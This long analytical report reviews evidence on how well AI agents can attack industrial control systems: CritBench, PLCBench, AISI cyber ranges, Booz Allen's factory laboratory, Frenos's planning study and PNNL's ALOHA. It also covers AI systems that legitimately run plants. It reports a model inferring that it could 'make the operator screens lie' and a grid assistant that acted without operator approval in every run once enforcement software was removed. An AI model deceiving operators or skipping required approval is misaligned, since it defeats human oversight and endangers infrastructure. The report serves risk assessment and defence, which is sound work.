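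Three of the models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The other two, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5, are open-weight, meaning people can download them and run them on their own computers. Keppler and colleagues report averages over three runs.

### Scores with and without specialised tools

The researchers also compared the models' performance with and without specialised tools. Without them, a model used an ordinary command line for almost everything and had to work out how to communicate in the substation's protocols itself. The tools handled the protocols and returned the results in an orderly form. The table shows each model's score in per cent without the tools and with them, and the difference in percentage points.

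| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live simulated devices | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7 → 94.7 (−1.0) | 85.0 → 93.3 (+8.3) | 60.1 → 98.1 (+38.0) | 82.5 → 95.1 (+12.6) |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5 → 96.9 (+16.4) | 90.0 → 86.7 (−3.3) | 25.5 → 82.4 (+56.9) | 69.8 → 89.4 (+19.6) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4 → 97.4 (+11.0) | 75.0 → 86.7 (+11.7) | 31.2 → 82.6 (+51.4) | 67.9 → 89.6 (+21.7) |
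| GPT-5 mini | 78.3 → 96.1 (+17.8) | 76.7 → 83.3 (+6.6) | 48.3 → 76.6 (+28.3) | 69.9 → 86.3 (+16.4) |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7 → 79.1 (+32.4) | 23.3 → 33.3 (+10.0) | 39.9 → 57.2 (+17.3) | 36.3 → 56.5 (+20.2) |

GPT-5.1's score on files fell by one point, which is less than one task out of 30 and probably not meaningful. On live tasks, the same model gained 38 points, or about eight tasks out of 21, and Qwen3.5 gained almost 57 points, or about twelve tasks. Gains that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

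GPT-5.1 could evidently interpret a substation's files without help, but it lacked a reliable way to communicate with the devices, which the tools provided. Keppler and colleagues think the tools helped because models no longer had to guess at commands and received results they could easily read.

This explanation fits the other four models less well. Their file scores also rose, by 11 to 32 points, so the tools must have helped them read as well as act. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, did poorly on everything and got only a third of the traffic tasks right even with the tools.

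Qwen3.5 with the tools scored 82.4% on live tasks, while GPT-5.1 without them scored 60.1%, so the tools more than made up for the weaker model. This matters for policy because a company can ban a user of its own service, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after Monterrey, but it can't ban someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

However, the tools helped the stronger models more. Without them, GPT-5.1 fell 39.9 points short of a perfect live score, and the tools closed 95% of that gap. They closed about three-quarters of the gap for Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5, just over half for GPT-5 mini and 29% for GPT-5 nano. A model still has to decide which tool to use and what to do with the output.

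Somebody also has to write the tools. Researchers at KIT who know the protocols did this once, putting their knowledge into software that every model could use. Langner predicted this kind of packaging, but here a model chooses and combines the tools instead of a person.

### Stated knowledge and working skill

A model has stated knowledge of a subject if it can answer questions about it correctly, and working skill if it can use that knowledge to get something done. KIT's *GenAI Cybersecurity for Energy Systems*, which describes the institute's research programme, lists one topic on what models know about OT security and another on the tasks they can perform.

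CritBench is not a pure test of stated knowledge. Keppler and colleagues conclude from the high file scores that models have "internalized" knowledge of the standard, but a model that can see the file may succeed by reading carefully instead of remembering. This hardly matters for judging attackers, since an intruder who has stolen a site's files could show them to a model too. The file tasks also give some evidence on how much a model can learn from a site's own records, a question that Monterrey and ZionSiphon left open. Models seem able to learn a great deal when the records follow a public standard, though records full of one engineer's private abbreviations would be a harder test.

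In *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026), from the same institute, also tested what models know without giving them documents to read. The questions were multiple-choice, like those in professional certification exams, and a score of 80%, a typical pass mark, represented a human expert. Many of the leading models passed the questions on general OT security concepts. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed those on a formal OT security standard, different from the one in CritBench. It scored 81%, and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse. No model passed the questions on procedures for configuring one vendor's IT security products, and the best score was 62.4%.

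The OT parts of that test were small. The part on the formal standard had 53 questions, so 81% means 43 correct answers, the fewest that would pass. The test's questions came from websites where exam candidates share them, and candidates tend to share the ones they found difficult or surprising. Models may also have seen some of the questions in training. The pattern is still plausible, because models know more about subjects that many people have written about publicly than about formal standards and the details of particular products.

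Weak recall offers little protection if a model can look things up, as Claude did at Monterrey. An exam without access to manuals will therefore underestimate what an agent with an internet connection can find out, at least about products whose manuals are public.

Working skill also has several parts. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) uses 2,000 tasks to test how well models write programs for analysing electricity grids. It divides their knowledge of the necessary software into recognition, recall, comprehension and application. Every model reached a limit, but at different points, so two models with the same overall score may need different kinds of help.

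Tools can also supply knowledge of how a grid behaves. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) describes a model for grid engineers that has access to a solver, a program that calculates how power flows through a network. The model needs the solver because it cannot reliably answer complex power-flow questions from its training alone. The solver gives the model some process knowledge, whereas CritBench's tools mostly supplied protocol knowledge. But to give accurate results, the solver needs an accurate description of the network, which an outsider may not have.

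Nobody has yet worked out how much tooling each kind of OT task needs. *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (2026) proposes estimating this for routine operations by keeping the model the same and changing only its level of support. CritBench compared only two levels of support, so its results cannot show which tools made the difference.

### Discrepancies in the results

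The CritBench paper's account of the hardest live tasks, in which a model has to make a serious change to a device, is hard to reconcile with its table. Keppler and colleagues write that success rates on these tasks were low, and they conclude that reliable work on live systems "remains a frontier". But GPT-5.1 with the tools scored 98.1% on the 21 live tasks. Its failures add up to less than half a task, so it can't have failed often at the hardest ones.

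The text may be describing the weaker models, or results that combine runs with and without the tools. GPT-5 nano lost the equivalent of nine live tasks even with the tools, and GPT-5.1 lost more than eight without them. The paper's abstract fits the table better, because it says models struggle with live systems "without specialized tools". Someone who read only the conclusion would underestimate the risk from the best model.

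The reported overall averages also don't match the table. Keppler and colleagues report that runs succeeded 58.1% of the time without the tools and 77.8% with them, a gain of 19.7 points. The simple means of the five models' scores in the table are 65.3% and 83.4%, a gain of 18.1 points. The different numbers of tasks in each group don't explain the mismatch, since each model's total already allows for them. Counting GPT-5 nano more heavily than the other models would lower both averages, but nothing in the paper suggests that anyone did so. The June 2026 conference version has the same figures. The two calculations agree closely on the size of the gain, which is the more important result.

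It's also unclear how many runs each figure represents. The paper gives every model an overall score (86.4% for GPT-5.1) that lies about a third of the way from its score without the tools to its score with them, as two runs without the tools and one with them would produce. The traffic scores are consistent with this. With the tools, every model's score equals a whole number of tasks out of 30, as a single run would give. Without them, two of the scores equal a whole number of tasks plus a half, which two runs could give but three could not unless some answers earned partial credit. If there was only one run with the tools, GPT-5.1's 98.1% comes from one attempt at each of 21 tasks. The large gains on live tasks would still hold, but differences of a few points between models would not mean much.

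### What CritBench leaves out

The live devices in CritBench are software that runs real protocol code, and vendors' equipment may behave differently. KIT has a laboratory with substation equipment from several vendors, and Keppler and colleagues plan to move some tasks onto hardware.

The devices also control nothing, so when a model opens a simulated breaker, the only effect is that a record changes from closed to open. The lack of a physical process matters more for assessing whether a model could damage equipment than whether it could cause a short blackout, and it means that CritBench provides little evidence about process knowledge. CritBench also doesn't test knowledge of operator procedure, because it has no dispatchers to notice a change and send out a crew.

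Each CritBench task states its goal, and the live tasks also give the device's address. An intruder would have to choose a goal and find the right device, but CritBench tests neither. It also has no equivalent of the exercises in which agents must cross a whole network. The instructions tell the model that it is a security analyst or an authorised tester, so the scores measure ability and don't show how often a model would refuse someone who gave a less respectable reason.

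Other features of the test probably make the models look weaker than they were. A typical GPT-5.1 run took 25 seconds and cost three US cents, and the slowest model typically took about a minute. Someone with a real target could let a model work for hours and correct its mistakes.

The models CritBench tested are also out of date. Nobody appears to have published CritBench scores for newer ones, but general tests of computer security suggest that scores can change quickly. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest tasks set by the UK government's AI Security Institute, up from 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Both models came after GPT-5.1, and by the autumn researchers were using even newer ones. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), a study of agents that monitor the health of machines, treats GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 as frontier models and includes none of CritBench's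 five.

Newer models still have some difficulties. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 300 questions about invented but realistic power system records. The models had to find the relevant records themselves and combine them. Their performance varied between the stages of finding evidence, reasoning about it and submitting an answer. The weaker models in CritBench had similar trouble connecting information from different sources.

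### Real controllers and simulated processes

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 benchmark from researchers in China and Britain, supplied two of the things that CritBench lacks. It connected agents to four commercial PLCs, each controlling a simulated physical process. An agent had to produce a stated physical result and make it last. It was given the PLC's network address, a description of the process and some readings from it. It was not told which protocol the PLC used, how its program worked or what its stored values meant. It had general programming tools and public software, but no tools made for that particular PLC.

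The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31.3%). GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 (19%). GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, but in all three attempts with only nine of them.

Most of the failures fall into two groups. In 98 runs, the agent never obtained a valid reading from the PLC, which is largely a failure of protocol knowledge. In another 62, the agent used the protocol successfully to change a value that mattered to the process, but it could not control the process well enough to produce and sustain the required result.

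Zhou and colleagues ran two further comparisons that show how outside help affects each kind of failure. In the first, they replaced the four PLCs with a software controller that used one common protocol. This made communication easier, and the agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs, compared with 137 of 240 on the physical PLCs. But it didn't make those changes more likely to produce the physical result. Half of those runs produced it, compared with 55% of the runs that got that far on the physical PLCs.

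In the second comparison, the agents received more detailed readings from the process. This did not affect whether they could communicate with the PLC, but among runs in which an agent changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. The extra detail apparently made up for some of the agents' ignorance of how the process would respond.

These results suggest that, with tools that handle the protocols, a capable model can come close to a perfect score when the goal is to change the state of a device, as GPT-5.1 did with 98.1% in CritBench. When the goal is a lasting physical result, changing the device's state is only the first step, and the tools do not handle the rest.

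Zhou and colleagues go further, arguing that attackers once needed to know a specific target before they began, but that capable agents can now gain much of that knowledge by interacting with it. They describe the lack of such knowledge as "eroding friction" rather than a lasting defence. The limits on each agent support this argument, because each had at most an hour and 100 actions, whereas Green and colleagues had expected laborious work at every new site.

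But the laboratory was easier for the agents than most plants would be. The researchers had confirmed in advance that every goal was achievable, so the tests left out plants where a safeguard like the town tank's float switch makes the goal impossible. There were also no operators to step in, and each test involved a single controller.

The agents also learned by trial and error, changing a value and watching what happened. A wrong guess used up one of their 100 actions in the laboratory, but at a working plant it can expose the intruder, as it did with Triton.

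## Laboratory exercises with frontier models

PLCBench gave each agent the address of a single controller. At a real site, an intruder would first have to find the controllers and often cross an office network to reach them. Four exercises with frontier models, the most capable models of their time, tested other parts of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sent models through a simulated network that included industrial equipment. Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, had models attack a laboratory built like a factory. Frenos, a security company, asked models to plan attacks on industrial sites. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude to re-enact attacks on a simulated water plant so that defenders could practise.

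The results include a 16-minute intrusion and success rates above 90%. These results are hard to compare because the organisers gave the models very different amounts of information and different tasks.

### An industrial test that depended on office skills

AISI's testbeds, which it calls cyber ranges, are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. In spring 2026, AISI had two. The Last Ones simulates a company's office network, and its attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology. In both, the model starts with access to the network.

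In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, but that it could not complete Cooling Tower. The model got stuck on Cooling Tower's IT sections, so its failure is little evidence of how it would have handled the industrial equipment. For that reason, AISI warned against concluding that the model was good at attacking offices but bad at attacking plants.

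By May, AISI had access to a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, and April's failure was only about a month old. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate on Cooling Tower anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI pointed out that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions without a new release.

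The May result is some evidence of OT skill, since a model must get through the industrial part to finish the range. But AISI's two posts do not score that part separately or describe what the model had to understand about the plant. The IT sections had stopped the April version, so the newer version may have improved mainly at IT. The April version might have managed the industrial part if it had reached it.

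Office networks have since become less of an obstacle. Zero Energy, a harder AISI range, represents a research company's network and, despite its name, has no industrial part. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published in December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

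AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the result gives plant owners less reason to trust their office network's defenses. If models can get through a well-protected office network, more intruders will reach the control system, and their knowledge of the plant will matter more.

### From network boundaries to a moving arm

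Booz Allen's exercise, published on 6 October 2026, used real industrial equipment. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, represents a manufacturing plant and has hundreds of IT and OT devices, including controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The company divided the network into office, intermediate and production zones, as a working factory would.

Help Net Security reports that the models received only the boundaries of the networks, though InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) says they also got some general directions. They had no engineering documents and no specialist guidance on OT. InfoCom, citing The Register, reports that Booz Allen used two leading models, which it declined to name.

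The models met all eight of the company's objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In a separate test, a model found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes. The models had to stop and get a person's approval before any action with a physical effect. InfoCom says they also needed approval before each attempt to exploit a weakness.

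The models gathered a good deal of information about the plant by themselves. One identified a protective relay on the network and flagged it as critical to safety. One also found that the SCADA software was connected to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. In the same test, the model's first attempt to change the operators' display had no effect because it had altered the wrong version, so it determined which version the control room was using and tried again.

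Green and colleagues expected this kind of detail to be laborious to gather. Help Net Security reports that a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. A purpose-built laboratory is probably easier to understand than a 20-year-old plant full of undocumented changes, but the models had no drawings of the laboratory. Their performance is the strongest evidence so far that a model can gather some kinds of plant knowledge quickly once it is inside.

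### Moving an arm and understanding a process

It is less clear that the models needed process knowledge. News reports of the exercise describe models reaching the control zone, taking over operators' screens, stopping a controller, starting a motor and moving the arm. None of these actions requires much understanding of how a physical process responds. Equipment such as a motor or a circuit breaker normally carries out a command it accepts.

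The robotic arm is the most demanding case. According to InfoCom, the model mapped the arm's protected zones and limits of movement before moving it. The movement was a chosen effect, because the model intended it and had good reason to predict it. But the arm's manufacturer had already worked out how to turn a command into a movement. Nobody has done the equivalent work for the invented town's water tank, where the effect of a pump command depends on the time of day.

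PLCBench is more informative on this point, because its agents often changed a relevant value without getting the required physical result. Booz Allen's perfect score doesn't contradict that finding, since the known goals in its exercise mostly ended with a device carrying out a command.

One of Booz Allen's models wrote that it could send commands to the controllers and at the same time "make the operator screens lie". *The Factory Is Still Running*, a Eurasia Review opinion article about the exercise, points out that the model inferred this ability and that nobody showed false measurements deceiving a real operator. The model did demonstrate a takeover of the whole screen, which any operator would notice. To be convincing, false readings would have to behave as the process normally does. For example, an operator who knows that the town's tank is always slowly filling or emptying would soon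 distrust a level that never moved.

The approval rule also makes the models' judgement harder to assess, because a specialist who approves only sensible requests will catch some of the mistakes an unsupervised model would make. News reports don't give the number of requests Booz Allen's staff turned down. If they turned down none, the rule only slowed the models, but if they turned down several, unsupervised models might have caused an accident or exposed the attack, as Triton's makers did. It is also unclear whether the 16 minutes included waiting for approval.

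### How Frenos judged a plan

Frenos tested models on planning and did not ask them to attack a network. It used six frontier models and four open-weight models, and did not name them. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides the 16,980 tests into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 runs in a simulator.

For each plan, the researchers told the model about the target, the access it already had, the actions it could take and the goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a sequence that led to the goal. A plan counted as a success if it would have reached the goal in the simulation, according to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*.

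These conditions are almost the reverse of Booz Allen's. Frenos supplied the plant knowledge and measured how well a model could reason with it. The nearest real case would be an intruder who had already stolen a site's engineering files and wanted to know how to use them. The test is relevant because ASD's ACSC considers such theft a serious risk, but it doesn't show whether a model could have collected the information.

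The scores also depend on what the simulator contained. Frenos sells a product that combines a digital copy of a customer's network with an AI agent. In February, Frenos (2026) described a catalogue of actions that the product uses, which lists the conditions an attacker must meet for each action and the possible outcomes. If the study's simulator worked similarly, a plan succeeded when each step created the conditions for the next. That would fit the errors Frenos reported, in which some plans left out necessary steps and others assumed access that the model did not have.

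A check of this kind can show whether a plan reaches a device. It can show whether the plan would then have the intended physical effect only if the simulator includes enough of the plant. For example, a plan to make the town's tank overflow by interfering with its PLC would succeed in a simulator that contained only the PLC, the pump and the tank, but fail in one that also contained the float switch. News reports don't say whether Frenos's simulator included physical processes, safety equipment or staff.

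### A wide gap between models

Three of the frontier models produced successful plans in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts. The other three did so in 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2%, higher than those three, while the best American open-weight model reached 5.2%. If Frenos divided the complete plans evenly, each model made 252 attempts, and chance could not explain differences this large.

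The label "frontier model" is therefore a poor guide to how well a system plans industrial attacks. The gap is hard to interpret because Frenos did not name the models. Some may have refused often. If Frenos counted refusals as failures, a low score could result from good safeguards as well as from poor planning, and someone who got around the safeguards might see a much higher score.

The scores seem inconsistent with Yeni Şafak's report that the differences between commercial and open-weight models point to gaps in safeguards. People can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so if safeguards explained the differences, the open-weight models should have done better than most of the commercial ones.

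A determined attacker may also be able to get more out of the models than the high scores suggest. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said that the researchers had used a relatively simple set-up and that a more capable one could have given the models "more of an edge" (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). CritBench's results with and without specialised tools make this plausible, but Frenos did not test it. A competent person working with the model could also have spotted some of the missing steps.

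### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

Frenos distinguished between two measures of success, as Key4biz explains. Coverage is the share of attack paths on which a model succeeded at least once. Consistency is the share of all attempts that succeeded. For example, a model that tried ten paths ten times each and succeeded three times on every path would have 100% coverage and 30% consistency.

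Reports of Booz Allen's exercise don't make this distinction. They mention several runs, and actions that failed in some of them, but give no success rate per attempt. "Eight out of eight" may therefore be closer to a measure of coverage. On that measure, GPT-5.5 also had a perfect score in PLCBench, although it failed in about a fifth of its runs. Similarly, the newer Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's ranges but failed at Cooling Tower more often than it succeeded.

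Whether coverage or consistency matters more depends on what happens after a failed attempt. An intruder who can keep trying unnoticed, or who has hundreds of possible targets, needs to succeed only occasionally, but one at a well-staffed plant may get a single attempt before someone investigates. Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack can disrupt operations. A model with high coverage and low consistency could therefore cause many accidental disturbances for each effect the intruder intended.

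### Three hours with Claude and a team of specialists

PNNL's exercise gave the model the most help. The laboratory wanted to speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders re-enact a known attack to see whether their protections would stop it. Programmers usually have to rebuild the attack from a written account. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) says this can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

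Loc Truong and his colleagues at PNNL built ALOHA, an agent based on Claude that does most of this work from a plain-English description. They tested it on a simulated water treatment plant. PNNL's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource* describes the plant as one of several infrastructure models used as platforms for training defenders. ALOHA took three hours to reconstruct an attack with more than 100 steps. PNNL estimates that this would normally have taken weeks.

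It is uncertain how much time ALOHA saves, because neither PNNL nor Anthropic reports timing a human team on the same attack. PNNL opens its press release by promising "minutes instead of weeks", but its figure for the water plant is three hours. In a second comparison, reported by AFCEA, an American association for defence communications specialists, ALOHA took about an hour to do a different reconstruction that had taken a person 20 to 30 days. Both comparisons suggest a very large saving, but neither includes the time the specialists spent building ALOHA.

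Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* explains that PNNL built the software that let Claude turn plain instructions into a long series of actions, including some ready-made tools. PNNL also supplied the simulated plant, and in ordinary use a human defender gives ALOHA the description of the attack. Claude turned the instructions into working actions and dealt with problems as they arose. For example, when one of PNNL's tools failed, Claude switched to another known method with the same result.

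Claude therefore started with a description of the attack. The exercise shows how quickly a model can carry out an attack that someone has already worked out, which is different from discovering how to attack an unfamiliar plant. An attacker with similar software would still need a description of an attack that works at the chosen site.

PNNL ran the exercise in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer one of Anthropic's frontier models when Anthropic published its account. A newer model might need fewer ready-made tools, but it would still need a source of knowledge about the plant.

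| Exercise | What the models were told | What they had to find out | Did anything physical move? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower, AISI | A goal, with access to the network | A way through the IT and industrial parts | No, the network was simulated | Failed in April 2026; 3 of 10 attempts succeeded in May |
| Factory laboratory, Booz Allen | Network boundaries and perhaps general directions | Which devices were there, what they did and how to affect them | Yes, including a robotic arm, after human approval | All 8 objectives met |
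| Attack planning, Frenos | The target, existing access, possible actions and goal | A sequence of actions that reached the goal | No, the models only wrote plans | About 90% for three frontier models; 17.9% to 31.9% for three others |
| Water plant, PNNL | Plain-language instructions, with ready-made tools | How to carry out the steps and recover from errors | None reported; the plant was simulated | More than 100 steps in three hours |

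Booz Allen's models started with the least information about their target, but the physical goals described in news reports were simple. No published account describes a model that started with so little information and had to produce an effect that depended on a complicated process. Such a test would come closest to showing what an outsider with an AI agent could do to an unfamiliar refinery or waterworks.

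### Who was trying to stop the models?

AISI's two spring ranges had no active defenders and few of the security tools that a real organisation might use. AISI also did not penalise the models for actions that would have set off alerts. A model would probably have scored lower on Cooling Tower against active defenders. However, AISI limited how much text a model could process in each attempt, and it expected a higher limit to improve the results.

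Zero Energy had automated protection but still had no staff to respond. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the result did not prove a model could evade a capable security team. In PNNL's method, defenders improve their protections between attacks but do not try to catch the agent during one.

Booz Allen's laboratory had more security. Firewalls, separated networks and security software on individual computers slowed the models, blocked some actions or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another way, but these delays could matter at a plant where someone is watching. News reports don't mention any control room staff trying to work out what was happening and respond.

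Help Net Security argues that the 16-minute run leaves a human defender almost no time to step in. That is true of the period before the model can act on the process. Some physical effects would then follow at once, such as a motor starting or a breaker opening, but others would depend on the speed of the process. If an intruder reached the town's PLC in 16 minutes and kept the pump running past the 4-metre mark, the water would still take an hour to lift the float.

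### What the organisers sell

Both companies that ran tests sell protection against the threat they measured. Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a range of AI security products that Booz Allen introduced in March 2026, including one that imitates AI attackers to find a customer's weaknesses. The company later launched a product to mislead AI attackers, alongside a separate report on how dangerous such attackers had become. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, the company says its methods cut these attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. It also wants infrastructure operators to face enforceable deadlines for showing they are ready for AI attacks, which would presumably bring it customers.

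Frenos sells simulated attacks on industrial networks. Its study therefore advertises both the danger and the company's way of measuring it.

These interests don't make the results false. Booz Allen called its findings preliminary and reported defences that worked. Frenos published low scores as well as high ones, and acknowledged it had not shown that AI could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. A company that only wanted to frighten customers could have left these things out.

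Commercial interest is more likely to have influenced what the companies chose to test. Booz Allen designed both the laboratory and the eight objectives, and an exercise in which the models meet every objective cannot show the limits of their abilities. Neither company named its models, so no one else can repeat the tests with the same ones. Eurasia Review argues that independent replication is needed before anyone can say how widely Booz Allen's results apply.

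AISI does not sell security products, and it names the models it tests and reports their failures. Its posts are the most useful of the four accounts for judging how quickly abilities are changing, although they contain little about industrial knowledge. PNNL funded its own work through a research programme. Anthropic, which benefits from evidence that its model helps defenders, provided Claude and published an account of the project. The main doubt about that exercise is over the estimate of weeks of human work, which comes from the team that built the faster alternative.

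### A public testbed

In July 2026, the US Energy Department's cyber security office (CESER) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and AI agents in power systems and OT. CESER (2026) explains that most benchmarks give different models the same fixed set of tasks. This allows a fair comparison, but it does not show how one model's performance would change with different tools or at a different site.

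Stormbreaker offers two ways to test how much domain knowledge an AI agent needs. Researchers can change one or more parts of the set-up, such as the instructions, tools or simulated environment, and measure the difference, or they can make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

Both methods could help answer the questions that the four exercises leave open. Researchers could give the same model the same goal with and without a plant's drawings to measure how much the drawings help. They could then add a safety device, a changing demand for water or an alert operator, and see which of these prevent the model from reaching the goal. Stormbreaker could produce such results, but CESER's announcement reports none.

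Stormbreaker is a government-owned testbed. CESER intends it for utilities, grid operators, energy technology suppliers and national laboratories, and asks interested organisations to get in touch. It extends an earlier testbed, Mjölnir, which lets the energy sector check whether AI models resist manipulation and whether they leak information, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Utilities can use Stormbreaker to study AI attackers and to find out how reliably a model would perform defensive tasks for their staff.

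## AI systems that run plants with permission

Some plant owners already let AI run part of the process. Developers of these systems had permission, sensor readings and engineers who could answer questions, all of which an intruder lacks. The other things they had to supply give a rough measure of how much an AI needs to run a process well.

Most of these systems learn from numbers and are not language models. Several use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually shifts toward the actions that score well. Engineers call the resulting rule for choosing an action a policy.

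### Cooling data centres and buildings

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres. Operators found it too much work to apply the settings by hand, so the next version controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how this version works. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different settings would affect energy use. It rejects any settings that would break a safety rule or whose outcome is too uncertain. A local control system then checks the chosen settings again before applying them, and operators can return to ordinary automation at any time.

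Google also limited the software to a narrower operating range than it might have, giving up some savings for safety. The energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Over roughly the same period, the number of training examples rose from about 12 million to more than 80 million.

Another Google team needed much less data. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues describe software that controlled the fans and water valves on one server floor. It adjusted them at random for three hours, within a safe range based on past records, and then ran the floor's cooling for about a day. For comparison, the team trained a second model on a week of the floor's records, 56 times as much data. The second model held temperature and pressure less steadily, and its running costs were about 7%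 higher when the team compared only the periods close to target.

However, the team gave the software plant knowledge as well as three hours of data. They specified which sensors were near which cooling units and that identical rows of servers would respond alike. They also had permission to disturb the whole floor.

Commercial buildings were harder to control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month trials at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The researchers had no accurate simulator and less than a year of records. The software read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, subject to 59 rules about the settings and 24 about their results. It cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other, compared with the conventional controller.

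Writing the rules took a lot of work. Building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every limit in mathematical form, and much of what they knew was operator procedure that nobody had written down. Sometimes their rules conflicted and left the software with no permitted action, so engineers and managers had to work out which rules mattered.

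Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that its data centres used nine watts of overhead for every 100 watts of computing in 2025, but does not mention the AI controller, so it is unclear how much cooling the controller still runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the building trials as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's controller as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind or Google, say their own reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to that controller.

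Other companies have continued the work. Phaidra (2026), which sells AI control systems, announced that its agent had reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% in live data centres when computing loads rose suddenly. It also said the cloud company CoreWeave was extending the agent across its liquid-cooled fleet. These are a vendor's claims, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve.

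### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, used a simulator at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Conventional automation had failed to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes.

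According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and used it to train the software to control the column. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the engineers trained the software further if they couldn't explain its behaviour or its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.

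The software first controlled the valves by itself in January 2022, 17 months after the project began. It ran for 35 days without an operator taking over. Fixed rules limited what it could do, the plant's alarms and safety systems stayed on, and operators could switch it off. Over the following year, the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the software, and by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years.

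The saving is large, but it is measured against people adjusting valves by hand, and the figures come from the plant's owner and its supplier. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage. The long period of use is more convincing than the percentage, because the plant's staff could have returned to manual control at any time.

None of these accounts includes a total for the engineers' hours. At Yokkaichi, the two companies met online weekly to produce a policy for two valves, and Yokogawa's staff commented on the plant's data daily.

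### Language models and the electricity grid

Recent grid projects give language models a more limited role, connecting them to simulators instead of live equipment. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for control room staff that works with a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a computer model that engineers keep updated with measurements. The language model chooses from a list of approved analysis tools, and ordinary software does the calculations. An operator must approve any action that would change the system or send a notification.

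The assistant succeeded in 93.7% of 590 runs on 118 tasks. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the software that enforced the rules, the same model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that called for it. The comparison partly guaranteed this result, because the removed software made the model wait, but it does show that the model did not wait for approval on its own. Without the software, only 39.2% of the model's answers contained numbers that the calculations supported.

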